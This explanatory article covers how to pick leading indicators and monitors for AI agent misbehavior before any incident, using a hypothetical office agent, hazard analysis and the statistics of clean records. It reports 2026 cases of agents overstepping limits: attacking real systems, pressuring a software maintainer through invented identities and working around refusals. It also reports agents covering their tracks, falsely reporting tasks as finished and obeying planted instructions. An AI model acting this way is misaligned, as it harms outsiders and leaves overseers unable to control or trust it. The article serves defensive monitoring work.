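# Choosing leading indicators of agent misbehavior before any incident has occurred

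## A new agent with no record of failure

A leading indicator of agent misbehavior is a measurement that changes when an AI agent becomes more likely to do harm, before the harm occurs. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools that let it read a file, search a database or send an email. Leading indicators are much older than AI agents. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) traces the chemical industry's first attempts to find them to the middle of the twentieth century, and concludes that decades of searching for general indicators that would suit a whole industry have brought little progress.

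Choosing leading indicators is harder for a new agent. The agent has never done harm, so the team deploying it has no failures to study but must still decide on the first day what to watch.

### One run in four harmless steps

A hypothetical company has an office agent with tools to read customer records, write files, run code and send email. It completes 2,000 runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish. The company's review capacity, the number of alerts its staff can examine properly, is 20 a day. Alerts on one run in a hundred would use all of it. The agent has now worked for 30 days, about 60,000 runs, without an incident.

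An employee asks the agent to summarize the month's complaints and send the summary to an outside design contractor. The agent makes four tool calls, each an action it takes through software.

1. It searches the customer records for this month's complaints and gets back 140 records, each with a name, a phone number and an account number.
2. It runs a short script that groups the complaints by topic.
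3. It writes the groups to a working file, with the full records under each topic.
4. It emails the contractor a clear one-page summary and attaches the working file for reference.

Each step has an ordinary reason, and the employee asked for the last one, but the contractor now has the personal details of 140 customers. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) opens with a similar leak.

The trajectory of a run, also called a trace or transcript, is the ordered record of the agent's steps and their results. A prefix is the part of the trajectory that has happened so far. After step 3, the prefix contains three calls, and no data has left the company. A monitor is software that reads the prefix as it grows and can raise an alert. At this point, it must work from those three calls, plus the email itself if the company holds outgoing messages for inspection.

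The email in step 4 is a harmful tool action, meaning a tool call that causes damage or breaks an operator's rule, whatever the cause. An incident is a run in which such an action takes effect. A near miss is a run in which a safeguard blocks the action, a person stops it, or it is harmless only by luck.

A leak matters to the company's customers whether it comes from the agent's carelessness or from an attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tests for both. In 22 of its tasks, the user wants an ordinary email, upload or spreadsheet entry, but the data that the agent attaches contain passwords or keys in plain text. In another test, the user wants a reply drafted and saved locally, but the agent sends it after reading a document in which an attacker has planted a note saying that the task is complete only after delivery.

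Good behavior at one step is also weak evidence of good behavior at the next. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents an agent that refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When asked to forward the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number, bank account and medical details unredacted. A monitor that counted refusals as a sign of caution would have given that agent a good score just before the disclosure.

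### Why the usual method needs failures

A lagging indicator measures harm that has already occurred, such as the number of emails last month that exposed customer data. OSHA's *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, recommends that employers use leading indicators to drive change and lagging indicators to check whether the change worked. The office agent's lagging count is zero and will stay at zero until the first leak.

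UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, does not accept lagging indicators alone, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). The paper's example of a leading indicator is a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. For an office agent, the equivalent would be a mail filter that blocks one of the agent's attachments when nothing else would have prevented harm.

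People normally choose leading indicators by studying past cases whose outcomes they know. They measure many things about each case before its outcome, keep the measurements that moved before bad outcomes but not otherwise, and set the alert threshold where it best separates the cases that ended badly from the rest. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) used this method in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They looked for economic series that behave unusually before a currency collapses, treated the crossing of a threshold as a signal of a crisis within 24 months, and ranked the series by how well they had predicted past crises. Exports were among the best predictors.

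In OSHA's smaller-scale worked examples, indicators are also chosen only after someone has been hurt. In one, an employer finds 22 injuries from trips and falls in last year's records and begins to track how often workers clear the floor. In another, drivers hurt in trucks that failed to stop mention that the brakes had squeaked beforehand, so squeaking becomes an indicator.

Builders of AI agents rely on failures too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting a test collection with 20 to 50 simple tasks "drawn from real failures". *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on completed trajectories labeled as successes or failures, so that it learns which prefixes tend to end in failure. The office team has 60,000 trajectories but no known failures among them.

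"Failure" in this work usually means that the agent did not complete its task, but an agent can complete its task and still cause harm. When Huang and colleagues checked retail customer-service runs against five explicit rules, they found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A team may therefore have records of many failed tasks but none of the harm it fears.

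A new agent can partly borrow another agent's record. *CURA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, applied a failure monitor, unchanged, to trajectories that a frontier model had planned. The monitor still ranked failed runs above successful ones about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but its alert threshold did not carry over, and the false-alarm rate tripled. Incident reports are also limited because, as Leveson points out, they yield precursors only of events that have already happened somewhere.

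### Counting alerts

Suppose the company's testers try out a monitor on 1,000 runs in a safe copy of the office and deliberately cause a leak in 50 of them. Those 50 runs are staged misbehavior, meaning harmful or near-harmful runs that people produce to test a monitor. The results below are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
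| All runs | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, often called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of harmful runs on which the monitor raises an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises an alert, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of alerts that are raised on harmful runs, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful. The testers set it at 5% for this table, but it is presumably far lower in the real office, and precision falls with it even if the detection rate and false positive rate stay the same.

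The table does not show lead time, which is the number of steps, or the time, between an alert and the harmful action. If the monitor raises an alert when the agent writes the working file in step 3, the lead time is one step, which may last two seconds.

After thirty days without a known incident, the team can fill in the harmless row of such a table but not the harmful row. It can run any candidate indicator over its 60,000 trajectories and count how many would have raised an alert. If few of those runs contained an unnoticed leak, the result is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues used only successful runs to set their alert threshold, aiming for alerts on 10% of them. The office team can adjust a borrowed threshold the same way, but it can't learn from its own records how many leaks the monitor would catch.

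The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings in published figures. Huang and colleagues use it for the share of successful runs on which the monitor raises an alert. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, report that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe trajectories, and they call this a high false-positive rate. The monitor in the table scores 4% by the first calculation and 49% by the second. Readers need the base rate and the detection rate to convert one figure into the other.

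Weather forecasters have had trouble with false alarm terms for decades. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. In *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), they noted that this figure is a false alarm *ratio* by the accepted definitions. The false alarm *rate* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions on which no tornado occurred. They also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals and found that 10 of the 26 articles with these terms had used them inconsistently. They advise authors to state how they calculate each figure, which would also help in papers on agents.

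### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator changes early enough before the harm for someone to act on it, and a stated mechanism links it to the harm.

A leading indicator has to come before the harm, and a monitor with an excellent detection rate can still fail this test. Huang and colleagues compared their method with older ones on four sets of agent tasks. Two of the older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failed runs on three of the sets, but their alerts came just before the run ended. Someone reading only the detection rates would have picked them. For the office agent, an alert on customer data in the "sent" folder gives no lead time, while an alert on customer data in a new working file comes a step earlier.

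A team with a long history of failures can sometimes use an indicator without knowing its mechanism. If a measurement has preceded forty past leaks, it is worth watching even when nobody knows why. With no past leaks, the team has no such statistics and needs a stated reason to expect that the measurement will warn of one. The working file is worth watching because the agent can attach any file it writes, so it could leak a file full of account numbers in one call. There is no similar reason to watch, say, the average length of the agent's emails.

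Collecting every available metric doesn't ensure that any of them will predict failure. Leveson notes that NASA's Space Shuttle program was gathering 600 metrics a month just before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict it. Plausible signals can also fail to be useful. The probabilities an agent assigns to its own words are a measure of its confidence, which might be expected to drop when a run is going wrong. *CURA* reports that these probabilities add nothing to what can be predicted about failure from the length of the run, a result that required failed runs to establish.

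Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption on which safety depends has broken or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act. This definition ties each indicator to a mechanism by which harm could occur. The office team assumes, for example, that customer records stay in the database unless a task needs them elsewhere. But people can state mechanisms only for harms they have thought of, and Leveson notes that they tend to judge an event impossible or very unlikely when they can't think of a plausible cause. Some indicators with a vaguer rationale, such as "this run looks unlike the others", may therefore deserve a place, though they are harder to defend and their alerts are harder to interpret.

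Whether a warning comes in time depends on who or what must act on it. Two seconds is enough for software that can hold an email, but not for a reviewer who opens the alert later. It also depends on whether anyone will act at all. Two years before the 1984 gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, an audit recorded inoperable alarms and most of the practices that led to the disaster, and the company never made sure that anyone fixed them. Warnings can also be neglected because there are too many of them. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and accuracy in people who receive too many alerts, most of them false, and a team that can review only 20 alerts a day can reach that point quickly.

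Responding to every alarm can do more harm than good if too many are false. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the limit for monitors that watch robots and interrupt them when an attempt seems to be failing. In one of its two main settings, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but interrupting the robot at each alarm would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of about 1% or less. The actual rate was 7.25%. In the other setting, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The office team can probably tolerate a higher rate than these limits allow, because a leak of customer data costs a company much more than a botched robot task, but it has to calculate the limit for its own response.

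How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. In *CURA*'s tests, stopping every run the monitor flagged cut the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, while handing the flagged runs over to someone else avoided the loss. An indicator that is too noisy to justify stopping a run may still be accurate enough to justify holding an email for a minute.

A team can choose from three kinds of leading indicator. An anomaly monitor compares each run with a baseline, a description of the agent's normal behavior, and raises an alert when the run departs from it. A tripwire is an alert on a single event that should never occur in legitimate work, such as the agent using a password that the company planted and that no task requires. A prediction from behavior uses what the agent has done, written or computed so far in a run to estimate how likely a harmful tool action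 is in the remaining steps.

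## Deriving candidate indicators from possible harms and other agents' incidents

A team whose agent has never failed can still work out what to watch. It can reason backward from the harms it fears to the conditions that would allow them, and it can count small events that share a cause with those harms, as oil refineries do. It can also read published accounts of other organizations' agents, several of which failed badly in 2026.

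### From losses to unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from Nancy Leveson, whose work on leading indicators is discussed above. She and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA covers the broken parts that older methods concentrate on, and also accidents in which every part works as designed but a person or program gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances. The office agent's leak was this kind of accident, because the search, the script, the file and the email all worked.

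The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and then the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is harm to something that people value. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case outside conditions. For the email tool, one loss is that strangers obtain customers' personal details. The hazard is an outgoing message that carries those details to someone with no right to them. The company controls the hazard but not what follows, since the contractor might delete the attachment unread or have a hacked mailbox. The hazard also comes first, so the company can measure it before a loss occurs.

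The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the office, the employee instructs the agent, and the agent commands the mail system. The mail system returns a confirmation that the message was sent, and the agent gives the employee a closing report. The diagram shows that nobody at the company learns anything about the working file between when the agent writes it and when the agent emails it, a gap that a monitor would fill.

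**Unsafe control actions.** Next, the analysts take each command and ask how it could create a hazard. There are four ways: giving the command, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. For "send email", the answers might be these:

- The agent sends customers' details to an outside address.
- The agent fails to send a warning about a suspicious login to the customer concerned.
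- The agent sends a message before the employee has approved the draft.
- The agent keeps working through a mailing list after the employee has canceled the mailing.

Each answer has to include the circumstances, because few commands are unsafe in every situation. The company's own fraud team, for example, may need a file of 140 account numbers.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might attach the working file because the file tool reported only "saved" and didn't indicate that the file held personal data. It might treat the contractor as a colleague because the same address book lists both. A customer's complaint might contain a planted instruction. The analysts also look for ways a correct command could go wrong after the agent gives it, such as the mail system forwarding a message to a list with outside members.

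STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a team can't use it to rank these causes by how often they will occur. A team with a new agent has no data for such a ranking anyway.

### Watching the assumptions

Each cause on the list stays harmless only while one of the team's assumptions holds. Leveson defines leading indicators as warnings about such assumptions and proposes writing the assumptions down during the hazard analysis. She adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND devised to help the US Army plan for an uncertain future. An assumption may be wrong from the start, or it may be true at launch and fail later, when employees find a new use for the agent or grow careless about checking its work.

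Leveson wants each indicator to come with the assumption behind it, a way and a time to check it, and an action to take if the assumption has failed. Five assumptions for the email tool, each with a measurement, could be:

1. **Customer records stay in the database unless a task needs them elsewhere.** Count the account numbers in every file the agent writes.
2. **Recipients come from the employee's request or the company's address book.** Count outgoing messages with an address that appears in neither.
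3. **Employees give the instructions, and documents only supply facts.** Count runs in which the agent reads a document from outside the company and then sends an email that the employee never asked for.
4. **Employees read a draft before they approve it.** Record the time between the draft's appearance and the approval. If half the approvals arrive within three seconds, people have stopped reading.
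5. **The mail filter recognizes customer data.** Each week, in a safe copy of the office, put 50 emails with invented customer records through the filter and record how many it blocks.

The measurements for files, recipients and documents apply to single runs, so each can raise an alert that someone must examine. The approval times and the filter test describe the whole office, produce one figure a week and use almost none of the 20 daily reviews. They can also give much more lead time. If the filter blocks 48 of the 50 test emails in March and 31 in May, the company may have weeks to repair it before a leak gets through. But neither figure can stop a particular leak, so the team also needs measurements on single runs.

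Some of these measurements will raise false alarms. For example, if an employee tells the agent to "do whatever the customer's letter asks", a monitor for unrequested emails will flag a good reply. The list also omits assumptions that people made without noticing. Other people's records of small and large failures are one way to find these assumptions.

### What refineries count

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had been tracking personal injuries, most of which come from accidents such as falls, and the injury rate had been falling. A review panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken this as evidence that its refining processes were safe. The US Chemical Safety Board then called for indicators of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The American Petroleum Institute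 published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754).

The practice sorts events into four tiers. The office equivalents in the last column are illustrations.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | Office equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with grave consequences, such as a death, or above a large set quantity | The agent emails 140 customers' details to a contractor |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences or in smaller quantities | The agent emails one customer's phone number to the wrong supplier |
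| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that opens or a process that leaves its safe limits | The mail filter blocks an attachment full of account numbers |
| 4 | Lapses in safety work, such as an overdue inspection or unfinished training | Nobody has run the weekly filter test |

Tiers 1 and 2 have common definitions, so companies can publish their counts and compare them. Tiers 3 and 4 vary with each site's equipment and procedures, and companies mainly use them internally. The office team can start counting in Tiers 3 and 4 on the day it launches the agent, but after 30 days it has nothing to enter in Tiers 1 and 2.

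A Tier 3 count can be misleading. When the filter blocks an attachment, a danger has arisen and the safeguard has worked. If blocked attachments fall from ten a month to two, the agent may have become more careful, employees may have sent it less work, or the filter may have stopped recognizing account numbers. Dividing by the number of emails corrects for the change in workload, but only a separate test of the filter can show whether it still works.

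### Whether small events predict large ones

Safety managers usually draw the four tiers as a pyramid, with rare disasters at the top and frequent lapses at the bottom. The picture goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at a ratio of 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses to each serious injury. Many managers concluded that reducing the small events at the base would reduce the disasters at the top in proportion.

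The shape alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because almost any collection of accidents forms a pyramid when sorted by severity, whether or not the minor and major ones are related.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, could not find the records behind Heinrich's pyramid. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), he also cited US workers' compensation data for 1999 to 2003, in which the frequency of claims below $2,000 fell by 34% but that of claims above $50,000 fell by only 7%. If the ratio of minor to serious accidents were fixed, both would have fallen by the same percentage. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found an even worse fit in Finnish data from 1977 to 1991, where the rate of fatal accidents tended to be higher when the rate of reported accidents was lower, with a correlation of about −0.82. Poor reporting may explain some of this, since workplaces that discourage reports of small accidents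 may also be dangerous in other ways.

However, Yorio and Moore (2018) examined 13 years of records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that lesser injuries at a site helped predict deaths there. The strength of the link depended on which lesser injuries they counted.

Separating the small events by cause makes these results easier to reconcile. Martin and Black (2015) reviewed injuries at seven large companies and judged that only about a fifth could plausibly have been serious or fatal. A fall from a ladder that bruises a knee might have killed the worker, but straining a wrist at a keyboard could not have. Preventing a thousand strained wrists therefore reduces the number of minor injuries without reducing the number of serious or fatal ones. Heinrich stated his ratio for accidents of the same kind, but many later users dropped that condition.

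The Chemical Safety Board found that the vent stack at the center of the Texas City disaster had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents. These near misses were relevant because they shared a cause with the explosion, unlike most of the injuries counted in the rate BP was watching.

The office team can use the same distinction to decide which near misses to count. Suppose the mail filter blocked 60 of the agent's emails in the first 30 days: 45 because an attachment was too large, 12 because an address did not exist, and three because an outgoing file contained account numbers. Only the last three clearly share a cause with the feared leak. If the filter blocks nine emails for account numbers the next month and the other counts stay the same, the total rises by only 10%, from 60 to 66, even though the relevant near misses have tripled. The bad addresses need a closer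 look, because a mistyped address on an email full of customer data could have belonged to a stranger. For each event, the team can ask whether a harm on its list would have occurred if the safeguard had been off or if they had been less lucky.

### What was visible before the 2026 incidents

Published incidents can reveal causes of misbehavior that a team would not have imagined. Anthropic argues that its own studies of misbehaving models help in this way, because once researchers can point to an agent that altered records or hid a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

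The incident with the best-documented detection happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise by acting against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

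Several signs were visible before anyone could have accepted that code. The agent had looked up the people who ran the project and created accounts under several names. When someone publicly questioned its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. None of this was needed for an exercise on a simulated network. But nobody was watching the agents for such behavior as they worked. The actions began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of July 28, when it detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The broad check on network traffic worked even though nobody had predicted what the agents would do.

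In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The agents had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had far more time than in an office setting, where a leak can take four steps.

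The signs differed from one incident to the next. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. Beforehand, it had tried to use payment credentials, looked for cryptocurrency and registered an email address, none of which its exercise required. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

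In all four incidents, the agent's first connection to an outside address came before any attack. That connection proved that the assumption "this agent has no internet access" was false, and a network log would have shown it at the time. Anthropic instead found the incidents by searching old transcripts. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts turned up three of them, which the company disclosed on July 30. The fourth happened in January but only came to light in August.

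Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, some on US government websites. The company sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. It describes their real-world effect as minimal.

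Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts how Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. In a form on a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. It then submitted the form to the Philadelphia police.

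Before Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide, little was visible except the kind of page and the text in the form. Detection took 72 days, from July 18 to September 28. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that the website had marked it as spam. The team that wrote the agent's instructions had assumed that its list of forbidden actions covered the harmful ones. An indicator based on that assumption would count the agent's actions whose type the instructions neither allow nor forbid.

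In *Agents of Chaos*, the source of the earlier example about a forwarded Social Security number, 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands, often trying to provoke them. The researchers were looking for trouble and usually saw it happen, so the study is little help in estimating how long detection takes in ordinary work. In several cases, though, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. This mismatch is another observable sign, and an office team can check for it by comparing closing reports with its own file and mail logs.

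### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

In most of the cases in Anthropic's October report, an agent that couldn't complete its task as given looked for a way around the restriction instead of stopping. The company calls this pattern "persistence". One agent couldn't reach a scientific tool that a university hosted and ended up running commands on the university's server. Another used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

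The more serious incidents show the same pattern. AISI reports that in a number of runs, a prompt error led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the permitted limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking, though in some runs the agent broke the rules even when it had the information it needed. Mythos 5 also made a series of attempts to get past obstacles before it published its package, searching for money and an email address.

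For the office agent, this pattern can be measured in tool calls. A monitor looks for a refusal, such as "permission denied" or a block by the mail filter, and then checks whether the agent tries to reach the same data or recipient by another route. The monitor needs to distinguish refusals from other errors. An agent that searches for the correct name after a "file not found" error is doing its job, but one that writes a script to open the payroll folder after being denied permission has ignored someone's decision to restrict access.

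This indicator suits a team with no incidents because the first half of the pattern, a refusal, occurs in harmless work. Suppose a person or system refuses the office agent something in 600 of its 60,000 runs, and in 90 of those the agent then tries another route. Reviewing every refusal would use all 20 of the team's daily reviews, while reviewing only the second attempts would use three. Reading those 90 old runs would also show the team what its agent does after a refusal.

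Two related measurements could warn earlier still. One is the share of tasks the agent can't complete with its permissions. When that share rises, the agent has more occasions to look for a workaround, and the company can remove the cause by fixing the permissions or withdrawing the task. The other is the share of refusals after which the agent stops and reports the problem. A fall in this share after a model update would be a warning even if no harmful action had followed.

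Anthropic has built a live monitor partly along these lines. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model probing aggressively at the limits of its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

A team that watched only for workarounds would miss misbehavior that doesn't involve persistence. Claude Haiku 4.5 faced no obstacle when it sent the police tip, Opus 4.7 simply assumed that a real company was a permitted target, and the office agent's leak in the running example involved no refusal.

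An agent's statements about harm were a poor guide to its behaviour in these incidents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's most serious case in a simulation. They added facts to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

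The agents' unprompted reasoning was not much more helpful. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of attacking trajectories, depending on the model. A monitor that flags only explicit mentions of harm would therefore miss many attacks. Tool calls and their results are a safer source for a first list of candidate indicators.

### What published incidents leave out

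Organizations can publish only the incidents they detect, so which incidents get published depends on how organizations look for them. AISI's alarm was triggered by unusual network traffic. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. But an agent that misuses a tool it has permission to use, inside one company, may leave no such signs. Published incidents probably underrepresent this kind of misuse, which includes the office agent's leak.

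Organizations are still looking for older cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed. Even a thorough search will miss behavior that the searchers don't know how to recognize, and companies choose how much to disclose.

The team can take warning signs from these cases, but their frequencies don't carry over to an office. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). Those agents were told to break into a simulated network, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. An agent that summarizes complaints has no such instructions.

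Published reports also omit how often a sign appears in runs without misbehavior, so readers can't judge how useful it is. In the worst of AISI's cases, an agent opened new accounts beforehand, but the report doesn't give the number of agents that did so in the 112 runs without unsanctioned actions. If many did, the sign is nearly worthless. The office team can count how often a sign appears in harmless runs using its own 60,000 trajectories. A sign taken from another agent's incident that appears in 6,000 of them would raise 200 alerts a day, ten times what the reviewers can examine.

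### Ten candidates for the office agent

The candidates below come from the hazard analysis of the email tool and the signs from the 2026 incidents. Some can serve as tripwires, such as a connection from the code tool to the internet, and others are useful only as weekly figures. There are more candidates than the team should adopt at once, and choosing among them requires tests on staged misbehavior.

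| Harm | Assumption | Measurement | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details leave in an attachment | Customer records stay in the database unless a task needs them elsewhere | Number of account numbers in each file the agent writes | Contents of written files |
| A message reaches a stranger | Recipients come from the request or the address book | Messages to an address found in neither | Requests, address book, mail log |
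| The agent obeys a planted instruction | Only employees give instructions | Unrequested emails after the agent reads an outside document | Requests, ordered tool calls |
| A bad email goes out with an employee's approval | Employees read drafts before approving them | Share of approvals within three seconds | Times of drafts and approvals |
| A leak passes the mail filter | The filter recognizes customer data | Share of weekly test emails that the filter blocks | Test results from a safe copy |
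| The agent reaches data that the company has closed to it | After a refusal, the agent stops and reports | Runs in which the agent tries another route after a refusal | Tool calls, error messages |
| An impossible task leads the agent to break a rule | The agent has the permissions its tasks require | Share of runs that meet a missing permission, by type of task | Error messages, task labels |
| The agent acts with someone else's access | The agent uses only the credentials issued to it | Tool calls with any other password, token or key | Login records |
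| The agent attacks or misleads outsiders through a website | The code tool cannot reach the internet | Outside connections from the machine that runs the agent's code | Network log |
| An employee relies on a false report | The agent's closing report matches what it did | Share of sampled runs in which the report and the logs disagree | Closing reports, file and mail logs |

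## What a clean record shows and why most alerts are false

The office agent has completed 60,000 runs without a known incident. That record puts only a loose upper limit on how often the agent could be doing harm. Because harm is rare, nearly every alert from an ordinary monitor will be false.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of harm and that no run affects another. The chance that one run is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the harm rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

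(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

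For the office agent, the bound is 3/60,000, or 1 harmful run in 20,000. At 2,000 runs a day, that is one harmful run every ten days. An agent with this harm rate would cause an average of three incidents a month, but about one in twenty such agents would cause none in its first month. To show that the agent leaks data less than once a year, the team would need three years without a leak.

The same arithmetic applies to tests before launch. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that counts how often agents do damage, calculates that it takes a few hundred clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the test prompts are. A stricter scoring rule can help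 because it also counts borderline cases, which makes the event more frequent. The office team does something similar when it counts near misses as well as leaks.

### Starting from a prior

The rule of three leaves out anything the team knew before the first run. A Bayesian calculation expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible harm rates, and updates it with the record. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which carries the same weight as having already seen a + b runs, a of them harmful. After n clean runs it becomes Beta(a, b + n), with an average harm rate of a/(a + b + n).

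The Beta(1, 1) prior treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. After 60,000 clean runs, the average estimated harm rate is about 1 in 60,000, or one harmful run a month. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard "neutral" prior, gives a bound of about 1 in 31,000 and an average of about 1 in 120,000. Even with that many runs, the choice of prior changes the bound by a factor of about 1.5 and the average by a factor of two.

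Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue from this sensitivity that people should use a prior that reflects what they know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. A prior centered on the old dye's known rate, 15 in 10,000, lowers the bound to 0.11%. The office team has no comparable rate to use, since the incident rates of other companies' agents don't carry over to its own tasks. It is safer with Beta(1, 1), which at least doesn't presuppose a low incident rate.

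### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes that runs are independent, and they may not be. Suppose that leaks happen only when a supplier's price list contains a planted instruction, and that employees reopen the same list all month. Hundreds of runs would leak in a month with such a list, and none would leak in other months. The 60,000 clean runs would then amount to one clean month, and with n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of months with leaks.

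*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) describes a general version of this problem in tests where an agent fails every attempt at the steps of a dangerous task. Suppose a hidden factor is present in 1% of cases, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails otherwise. Each step, tested separately, succeeds 1% of the time. An evaluator who assumed independence would estimate the chance of completing two steps in two attempts at 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 100.

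A clean record is also weaker evidence when progress carries over from one attempt to the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. From this record, they conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 deployment attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. Files on a shared drive can preserve progress in this way. One run can leave a file of account numbers there on Monday, and another can attach it to an email on Friday.

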